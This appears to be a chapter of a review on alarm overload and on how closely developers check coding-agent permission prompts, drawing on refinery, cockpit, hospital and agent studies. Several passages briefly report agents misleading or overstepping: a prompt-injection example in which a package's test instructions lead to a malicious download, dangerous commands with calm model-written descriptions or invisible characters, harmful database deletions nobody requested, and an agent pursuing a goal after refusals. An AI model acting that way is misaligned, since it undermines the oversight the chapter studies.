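| While typing the description | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87.2% |

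Overall, 36% of people ignored the message at the five quiet moments and 80% at the four busy ones. People ignored it significantly less often while waiting than during a break between tasks. Someone who has just finished a video may already be thinking about the next step, while someone waiting for a page to load has little else to do.

The message stayed on the screen until the person answered it or closed the page. People who saw it ten seconds into the video could have waited and answered when the video ended, but most never answered it.

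The table counts clicking "Dismiss" as a response, not as ignoring the message, because some people in a pilot test had dismissed it after deciding that it might itself be malware. The table therefore shows how many people responded, but not how many chose well. A bored person waiting for a page might click on anything. People who responded at quiet moments moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which suggests that they were reading. But only 77 of the 380 people who responded were in the busy groups, so the mouse comparison leaves out most of the people who were interrupted.

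The moments also differed in how long people had to respond. Someone about to close the window could leave within a second. Jenkins and colleagues adjusted for this, but the moment largely determined the time available, so the effects of the two are hard to separate completely. The scanner experiment scored whether the answers were right and gave people about seven seconds for each warning in every condition, so it had neither problem.

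### Finding a natural break

Researchers had looked for good moments to interrupt people long before this, mainly to protect the work being interrupted. In 2004, Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey interrupted people at different points in a task and found that the timing affected how the participants felt. The usual advice from this research is to wait for a boundary between subtasks, such as the end of a paragraph, when the person has less to keep in mind. Someone interrupted in the middle of a subtask has to switch attention away and back again, instead of switching once, and may hurry through the message to avoid losing their place.

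Software can't easily tell when a person has reached such a boundary. Jenkins and colleagues chose events that a browser can detect, such as a page loading or a move to another website, but these are only rough signs. A person comparing prices may switch between two shops' websites ten times without finishing anything. A wait is easier to recognize because the software causes it.

### Before or after the choice

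Attention also depends on when a message appears relative to the decision it concerns. In *Timing is everything?*, Egelman, Tsai and colleagues (2009) had people in a laboratory shop online for batteries and sex toys, with icons showing how well each shop protected privacy. The team contacted 46 vendors and persuaded eight to adjust their prices so that the researchers could control how much extra the more private shops charged, according to *Conducting Usable Security Studies* by Cranor, a member of the team.

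The timing of the icons changed how much extra people paid for privacy, though it mattered less for people who looked at several sites. According to a student's 2010 summary of the study, people who saw the icons earlier were more likely to pay. This is probably because icons beside the search results can influence which shop a person opens. Someone who first sees the icons inside a shop has to go back and start again to act on them. People who visit several shops see the icons before they buy, whenever the icons appear.

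H-BRS's *Noticeable Contextual Indicators* (2015), a design guideline based on Egelman's thesis, warns against showing an indicator before or after the decision, because the user will then decide without it. Icons beside search results follow this advice, although they may seem too early, because for many shoppers the real decision is which result to click. A designer who thinks the decision happens at the "Buy" button will show them too late.

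In 2015, Rebecca Balebako and colleagues had people install and play a history quiz app, then asked what they remembered of its privacy notice. People remembered the notice better if it had appeared while they were using the app than if it had appeared in the app store. But a notice in the app store lets people refuse the app before it collects any data. People can also remember a notice without acting on it, so this result doesn't show that interrupting them during a game leads to better decisions.

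A late notice can still be useful if people can undo what they did. *Noticing notice* (2007) reports a study of 222 people installing software that behaved like spyware. A short summary shown before installation, in addition to the license agreement, reduced installations. When the summary appeared after installation, a significant number of people uninstalled the software, although uninstalling a program doesn't retrieve the data it has already sent.

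### Which prompts can wait?

Jenkins and colleagues recommend delaying messages that are important but not urgent, such as those about software updates, backups and malware scans. They don't extend this to certificate warnings, which require immediate attention. A person opening their bank's website is busy, but a warning delayed until they were less busy might appear after they had typed their password.

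Delaying a prompt is safest when the user can reverse the action or when the action can wait too. Software can change a setting, or edit a document whose earlier version is still available, and ask for a review when the user has time, provided nobody relies on the result in the meantime. A bank transfer can't be reversed once it goes out, but if it is due on Friday, a request on Tuesday to approve it can wait until the user has finished a meeting.

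The software has no such choice when an irreversible payment has to go out now. It has to interrupt the user and hold the payment until they answer. Holding the payment prevents the user from ignoring the request, as most busy people did with Chrome's message, but the prompt still interferes with what they were doing. People in the scanner had to answer each warning within seconds, and those still remembering a code got nearly a quarter wrong. A payment prompt with no time limit would at least let the user finish a sentence before answering.

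### Agents whose users are doing something else

Timing is harder with AI agents because users often turn to other work while the agent runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that agents should always get approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, but generally not for reversible ones. That advice helps determine whether to ask, but the user may still be absorbed in something else when the prompt appears.

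*Calm Agent* (2026) proposes that the timing and prominence of a request should depend on the consequences of delay and on what the user is doing. Questions that can wait stay quietly available, while urgent ones get a stronger signal. When several agents run at once, individually reasonable requests may arrive together or interrupt the user one after another. Grouping them reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent decision, and putting one task first makes the others easy to overlook. *Calm Agent* treats this as unsolved.

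The number of requests does not fully measure the burden on the user, since one question may take two seconds to answer and another ten minutes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore limits how much user attention agents can use on each task, and compares agents at an equal number of interruptions and at an equal burden on the user. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) place checkpoints within a task according to how much of the user's time each is expected to take or save.

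An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who oversees several agents and is only sometimes available. Each agent lacks one piece of information but has other work that doesn't depend on it. For example, an agent that needs to know something before it can recommend a supplier might submit its question and continue extracting prices. It can also search existing records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. But in each period the agent can either search or work, so searching slows the rest of the task.

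This model concerns missing information rather than permission. An agent may find a delivery date in an old email, but usually not the user's consent to a new payment. It can still continue work that doesn't depend on that consent.

The longer a request waits, the more the situation may change before the user answers. Even without a long delay, Grigorev lost a database because the file behind "terraform destroy" was no longer the one Grigorev had in mind. If a request has waited for hours, an agent would need to check whether the command's effect has changed since it asked, and ask again if it has.

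## How many alarms can operators, pilots and nurses handle?

Experienced control-room operators can handle about 25 alarms in ten minutes before a backlog forms, at least in a simulator where they have nothing else to do. Industry guidance sets much lower limits of one or two alarms in ten minutes during normal running and ten during an upset. Aviation rules rank alerts by urgency instead of capping their number, and aircraft suppress minor alerts at critical moments. Intensive-care nurses often face more alarms than control-room guidance would allow, and most of the heart-rhythm alarms are false.

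### The Milford Haven explosion

On July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the storm disrupted several processing units. About five hours later, part of the plant exploded. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that one vessel's outlet valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Operators kept pumping liquid into the vessel until it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A corroded pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

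Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* that the two operators on duty received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. The explosion caused 26 minor injuries and £48 million of damage. HSE blamed the number of alarms, their poor ranking and badly designed displays.

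The operators had longer to act than those last minutes, which are the best-known part of the story. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms lasting five hours. More liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, and an operator who noticed this early could have stopped the pumping. But no display compared the two flows, and the stream of alarms left little time to work out the difference.

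A similar accident happened in 2022 at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where a fire killed two workers. For nearly 12 hours, the operators had been dealing with an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than people can handle them. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* counts 3,712 alarms in that time, or about 52 every ten minutes across the operators on duty. The board concluded that the excess alarms contributed to delays and errors.

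### Where the limits come from

The best-known limits are in EEMUA 191, a guide that a British-based association of industrial companies first published in 1999. The fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 are aligned with the guide. The table follows the summary of all three in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

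| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | less than 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Priority of alarms | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | far from this mix |

For these measurements, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. Plants track floods separately because an average can hide them. In an example from *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016), an operator averaged 16.5 alarms an hour overall, 7.9 outside floods and 100.7 during them.

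The target of one alarm per ten minutes comes from a rough estimate of how long an operator needs to deal with an alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre puts this at about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond. VanCamp, who sat on the ISA-18.2 committee and worked for a control system vendor, says the limits are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the standards, and that more research is needed to validate them.

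Some of that research suggests that people can work faster than the limits assume. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, students running a simulated pipeline responded equally quickly at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. The second tested professionals for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, where low-priority alarms began to pile up. At that slower pace, handling 30 alarms one at a time would take nearly 13 minutes.

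In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011) report on 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators. The operators were about twice as fast as the students when there were 20 alarms in ten minutes but no faster when there were only ten, so experience helped only at the higher rate. Even so, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), the journal article on the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

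These experiments set an upper bound on how many alarms operators can handle, because the participants had no other work. Real operators also adjust the process, answer the radio and fill in logs. Chemical Processing therefore argues that a limit on alarms means little unless it specifies how much other work the operator has.

### Removing and hiding alarms

Plants usually meet the limits by cutting alarms rather than hiring more operators. In alarm rationalization, a team reviews each alarm, decides whether it should exist, gives it a priority and records the reason. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined operator response.

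A full review takes a lot of work, so many plants begin with the alarms that go off most often. VanCamp describes a pattern in which ten sources, out of many thousands, produce about 80% of the alarms. Some of these "chatter", switching on and off several times a minute because a measurement hovers around its limit. Engineers can often fix this with a short delay. Others are redundant, as when a pump stops and sets off separate alarms for the pump, the low flow and the low pressure.

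Redundant alarms may add very little information. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1972 study in which a skilled operator who received seven alarms at once never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one.

Suppression keeps an active alarm from reaching the operator. Engineers can build it into the system, for instance by turning off low-flow alarms for a pump that is supposed to be idle. Shelving is a temporary form of suppression in which the operator hides a nuisance alarm. In a well-designed system, the alarm returns after a set time. Both methods lower the alarm count even if the fault is still there, so plants also need to track which alarms are hidden.

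The evidence that all this prevents accidents is limited. *Managing the unexpected*, by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, describes a 2025 simulator experiment in which four groups, mostly of chemical engineering students, ran a formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support. During an alarm flood, the group whose alarms were prioritized made fewer errors than the group whose alarms were not (p = 0.034), although both received similar numbers of alarms. When there was no flood, their error rates were about the same. The difference during the flood was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, so it needs confirming.

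A third group had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early and suggested what to do. The AI system made recovery faster in the two easier scenarios but did not significantly reduce errors during the flood. Adhitya and colleagues had similarly found that predicting alarms before they sounded helped people diagnose a fault sooner but not more accurately.

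Regulators are also cautious about relying on operators. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* credits a basic alarm and the operator's response with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which in effect assumes that the combination will fail at least one time in ten.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories in the cockpit

Pilots get fewer alerts than refinery operators but may have only seconds to respond. The US certification rule for large aircraft, section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations, therefore sorts alerts by how soon the crew must notice and act.

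| Alert | When the crew must notice | When the crew must act | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | immediately | immediately | red |
| Caution | immediately | afterward | amber or yellow |
| Advisory | less urgently | possibly later | anything but red or green |

A warning or caution must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound. The rule also requires manufacturers to prevent unnecessary alerts and to provide a way to silence any caused by a fault in the alerting system. But designers must not put the silencing control where a pilot could press it by "habitual reflexive action".

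Aircraft also delay many alerts during takeoff and landing until the crew has time to deal with them. The Airbus A320 holds back most minor alerts from 80 knots on the runway until it has climbed to 1,500 feet, and again from 800 feet on the way down until it has slowed to 80 knots after landing. A pilot who brakes at high speed because of a trivial fault may run off the end of the runway, so it is safer to take off and read the message in the air. An engine fire still triggers an alert, although some aircraft delay even that for a few seconds around liftoff.

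Inhibiting alarms is easy to justify in a cockpit because engineers know in advance which faults can wait two minutes. But the evidence that it helps is mostly indirect. Flying has become much safer since aircraft adopted these systems, but engines, training and air traffic control also improved.

Ranking alerts did not protect the crew of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor made the aircraft behave as though its nose was too high. The captain's control column began shaking at takeoff to warn of a stall, and continued for most of the flight. Messages also warned that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Then an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew could have stopped it by switching off the electric trim, which moves part of the tail, but they never did.

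In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined why pilots had not responded as Boeing expected. Boeing had tested the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator without simulating the failed sensor, so its test pilots did not face the other alerts that the failure would cause. The board concluded that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload, and recommended that manufacturers account for their combined effect. People may therefore respond well to a single alert in a test but poorly when several appear at once. Ranking the alerts by urgency couldn't solve this problem because one of the most urgent, the stall warning, was false.

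### Alarms at the bedside

Hospitals have a much worse false-alarm problem. In a study published in 2014, the nursing researcher Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at one San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most only appeared on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

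That is about 1.3 audible alarms per bed every ten minutes. A nurse with two patients would receive about 2.6, a rate that would count as poor under control-room guidance. Nurses also give drugs, move patients and talk to families, and they may hear alarms from other nurses' patients.

Drew's team checked 12,671 alarms for arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms, and found that 88.8% were false. Common causes included weak electrical signals and pacemakers that the monitor misread. Of the 168 alarms the team confirmed as true for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. More accurate monitors would still have sounded these alarms, but a longer delay before sounding might have prevented them.

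Ignoring an alarm can still be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, received reports of 98 serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. From 2014, it required hospitals to make alarm management a priority and identify their most important alarms. Unlike EEMUA, it did not set a maximum number of alarms per nurse.

### How quickly do nurses respond?

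Two studies by the pediatrician Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video recordings from a children's hospital to test whether false alarms slow nurses down. Their results differed. In the first, published in 2015, nurses took longer to respond if they had received more alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours.

The second study, published in 2017, was larger and covered 38 nurses and 100 children on an ordinary ward. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. The typical response took 10.4 minutes, but this time the number of recent unnecessary alarms had no measurable effect on response time. Response times grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift, from about six minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth. This fits tiredness or a growing backlog of work better than habituation to recent alarms.

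The nurses also seemed to consider which alarms mattered. They responded in about 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal arrhythmias, and roughly twice as fast as usual when the patient had needed help after an earlier alarm. They were slower when a parent was in the room, perhaps because they expected the parent to call if something was wrong. So a slow response isn't always careless. But nurses with less than a year of experience responded about twice as fast as their colleagues. Experienced nurses may have been better at recognizing false alarms, or years of false alarms may have made them less responsive.

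### Prescribing alerts

Hospital software also interrupts doctors when they order a drug that might be dangerous, such as one the patient is allergic to. These alerts are closer to an agent's approval prompts, since the doctor must decide whether a specific action should go ahead. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

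As with browser warnings, the override rate doesn't show how many decisions were wrong. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues analyzed 157,483 alerts shown to clinicians treating outpatients and found that the clinicians overrode about 53% of them. They checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about 53% of that sample appropriate.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. They also accepted fewer when a larger share of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced alerts did not decline over time, which suggests that clinicians were not simply getting used to them. The number of reminders in a visit and the share that were repeats seemed to matter more than how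 long an alert had been in use.

### Does cutting alarms help?

In 2014, Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported that a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center had cut its audible alarms by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. The team silenced minor alarms that nurses rarely acted on, and reclassified the more dangerous ones as crises that required an immediate response. They found no harm from missed alarms. But the study compared only one ward before and after the change, and missed emergencies are so rare that a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

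Ranking prescribing alerts by severity also appears to help. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One showed all the alerts the same way, while the other ranked them. Clinicians accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the hospital with ranked alerts, compared with 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the hospital with ranked alerts didn't let clinicians override those alerts, so the 100% doesn't measure their attention.

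Blocking an action can also be dangerous. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to an alert that almost completely blocked them from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time with the alert, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, and the researchers stopped the trial early. An alert that people can't click past prevents careless approvals, but it is also harder to override when it is wrong.

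These hospital studies give better evidence than the control-room studies that reducing or ranking alarms changes what people see and how they respond. They give much less evidence that patients do better as a result.

### What carries over to software?

A person supervising an AI agent has little of the support these professionals get. Control-room operators are trained for a particular plant and paid to watch it. *Measuring Control Room Mental Workload With A Multi-Dimensional Measure* (Alday and Terranova, 2012) quotes a US pipeline rule that requires a review at least once each calendar year to confirm that controllers have enough time to analyze alarms and react to them. After the Toledo fire, the refinery began tracking consoles that received too many alarms in ten minutes, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*. A developer usually supervises an agent while doing something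 else, and may be the only person who knows how many prompts appeared.

Approval prompts also differ from alarms in that most appear when nothing is wrong and the agent only needs permission to continue. An alarm is supposed to mean that something is wrong and the operator has to act. VanCamp lists routine prompts and reminders among the common misuses of an alarm system. A team that applied rationalization to a coding agent would probably start by removing prompts for listing files or running harmless tests. It might also vary the appearance of the remaining prompts by how much damage the action could do.

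The numerical limits are harder to transfer to software prompts. A developer who answers 100 prompts in an eight-hour day gets about two every ten minutes, which is roughly the maximum manageable average in the control-room standards, but may not be able to judge them well. The simulator experiments mainly measured how quickly operators responded to alarms, and trained operators often know the right response in advance. A developer may have to read an unfamiliar script and work out what it would do, which can take far longer than 26 seconds.

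Trained operators can stop responding to alarms even when the rate is close to the limit. The standards treat 12 alarms an hour, or 288 a day, as the most an operator can manage over the long term. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators at an Australian gas plant routinely ignored 300 to 400 alarms a day before an explosion there in 1998. That averages two or three every ten minutes, well within what the professionals in the simulator could handle. The plant's operators probably had time to respond but had learned that most of the alarms didn't matter.

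## How carefully do developers check what a coding agent asks to do?

Developers often push back on a coding agent's plans, but they approve nearly all of its individual requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also reported an experiment in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automatic reviewer stopped 89% of them. The testers had little reason to be careful, so developers working on their own code may do better. But surveys and accident reports also suggest that many requests get little or no scrutiny.

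### What the developer sees

Coding agents read files, edit them and run shell commands, and products differ in which of these need approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the agent can read files in the project folder without asking, but must ask before editing most files, fetching most web pages, or running any command outside a built-in read-only set. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach. It may have to ask before acting outside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Zhong and colleagues compared six agents and found that, by default, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor change files inside the project without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask first.

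Anthropic gives an example of a prompt for permission to run a project's tests. It shows the description "Run the test suite", the command "npm test", and a notice that the command requires approval. The developer can approve it once, approve it and stop being asked about commands that start with "npm test", leave the decisions to the automatic reviewer, or refuse. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the rule for that command permanently for that project, whereas a general permission to edit files ends with the session.

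File edits are easier to check than commands because agents can show a diff, which lists the lines to be removed and added. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks diffs among the most informative kinds of prompt and one-line commands among the least. Even a short, familiar command can run code that the prompt doesn't show.

The description above the command can also mislead, because the agent's model writes it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a dangerous command may come with a calm explanation, and that invisible characters can disguise the command. It recommends that the prompt show the software's own warning before the agent's explanation.

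### Approving commands but rejecting plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had already reported that users approved 93% of permission requests.

The rise from 93% to 97% might mean that users became less careful or that agents made fewer bad requests. Over the same months, more users were writing rules to let familiar commands run without a prompt. The remaining prompts should therefore have included a larger share of unfamiliar requests, which people would probably refuse more often.

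*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and the results help explain why people treat plans differently. The most common reasons developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working were that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

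Developers can spot most of those common problems in a plan a few paragraphs long, but seldom in a single command. Risky commands may also be rarer than misunderstandings. But the answers suggest that developers supervise agents mainly to get the software they want, and secondarily to prevent damage.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those who did, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference could easily be due to chance. Across all respondents, the share who often skipped close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

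Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

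Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without checking closely. They may be more careful in general, or reading diffs may give them a better idea of what the agent is doing. All of these answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without a close look can be sensible.

### Turning the prompts off

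Many developers no longer see some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% figure combines very different decisions, because turning off prompts for "npm test" removes little protection, while bypassing permissions removes nearly all of it.

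In June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% of these rules allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it, so in practice the second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first.

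Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of all command-line users had a very broad rule. OpenAI has also seen very broad rules in its internal traffic, where a sizable minority of users allow every command that begins with "python". OpenAI says users approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

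The 97% approval rate leaves out actions that developers have allowed in advance, which are some of the actions they supervise least. For example, a developer who has allowed all Python commands never sees a prompt for a Python script that deletes a database.

More experienced users turn the prompts off more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes data that Anthropic published in February 2026, in which new users let Claude Code approve everything about 20% of the time and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist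 anywhere else*, noting that experienced users allow much more but don't intervene much more often.

The extra interruptions are weak evidence that developers are watching carefully. A developer who has turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action when the agent proposes it, so some interruptions replace refusals. Interrupting also works only if the developer is quicker than the command, and deleting a folder may take less than a second. But it works well when an agent has misunderstood the task and would otherwise spend the next ten minutes on the wrong thing, which is the problem developers say they correct most often.

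Since then, Anthropic has changed the default. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, in which the automatic reviewer makes most of the decisions. Anthropic's approval rates therefore describe manual approval, which new users now have to choose.

### One dangerous command per session

To compare people with the automatic reviewer, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

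The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
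| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the human tester and the reviewer approved it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). That is six more than the reviewer would have stopped alone, and 800 more than the tester would have stopped alone.

The testers were also a poor backup for the commands the reviewer missed. They blocked about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If they had blocked both groups at the same rate, they would have stopped about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of six. The commands the reviewer missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too, though six is a small number to draw conclusions from.

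People also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's block rate stayed the same.

### Would developers do better on their own code?

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to support making auto mode the default. The counts may still be accurate, but another group would need to repeat the study before anyone could treat 13.6% as a general figure for how well people review.

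The testers also had nothing to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. A person who approves a deletion in a test environment may correctly assume that nobody needs the files. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness, and people heeded warnings more often in everyday use than those studies suggested.

Busse and colleagues' experiment with signed messages gives a rough idea of how much the stakes might matter. The prospect of losing less than a dollar reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. An improvement of that size would raise the testers' rate to about 27%, still far below the reviewer's. The two tasks were very different, though, and losing a week's work is much worse than losing a dollar.

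The comparison covers only dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so it's unclear whether the people who blocked the dangerous command had recognized it or were refusing more of everything. In March, Anthropic had reported that the automatic reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases of overreach. It also said then that the reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how carefully people typically review, not how well they can.

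Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't show whether any one tester became less careful. Only testers whose sessions produced more than 50 prompts could see the dangerous one that late, and people who approve quickly get through more prompts. The late group may therefore have included more people who were careless from the start. Habituation, tiredness and a wish to finish could also have contributed to the drop. In November 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* still proposed testing whether developers review less closely as requests accumulate in a session.

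Even the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it about 83% of the time. Habituation during the session can't explain that, because they had seen few prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work with coding agents, or from years of clicking through other dialogs. They may also have failed to understand the command, trusted the agent, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Similarly, in the dialog experiments with online workers, more than half of the people missed a changed message after seeing just one plain dialog.

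Even if repetition caused the whole drop, limiting sessions to a few prompts would recover only about 12 percentage points, and five out of six dangerous commands would still get through.

### Evidence from real sessions

Studying real sessions avoids the problem of low stakes. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

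A different weakness of this comparison is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who follow that advice will review manually where errors do the most damage. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, auto mode would have a lower share with serious harm even if it were no safer.

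The day after Anthropic's article appeared, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In one of his examples, a package's instructions say to download some model files before running the tests, but the download tool is malicious. Willison couldn't see how any automatic reviewer would catch that. A person reading the approval prompt would probably miss it too, since the command looks like ordinary test setup.

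### What developers say about their own attention

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table shows some of their answers, and respondents could give more than one.

| Survey answer | Share of 107 |
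|---|---|
| I pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

More people said they pay close attention to the requests than said they read them carefully, so some must pay attention in another way. They may look for particular signs of danger, since 31.8% said they check which file a request names and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

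Checking risky requests more carefully is a good strategy if people can recognize them at a glance. Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. They were different people with less to lose, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest caution about what people say they would catch.

The estimate that one in three had grown less careful is probably too low, according to Salerno and colleagues, because it relies on self-reports. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." That could be habituation, but it also sounds like a reasonable inference that the next request will be like the last ones. Another interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Reading such stories shouldn't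 reverse habituation, so at least some people seem to be adjusting to what they believe about the risk.

People also checked less carefully for reasons other than repetition. One person often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Several paid less attention when the agent was in a sandbox, which makes sense as long as the agent can't escape the sandbox and there is nothing valuable inside it.

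Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Agents often try another approach when someone blocks the first. That's useful only if the developer objected to the particular command rather than its purpose.

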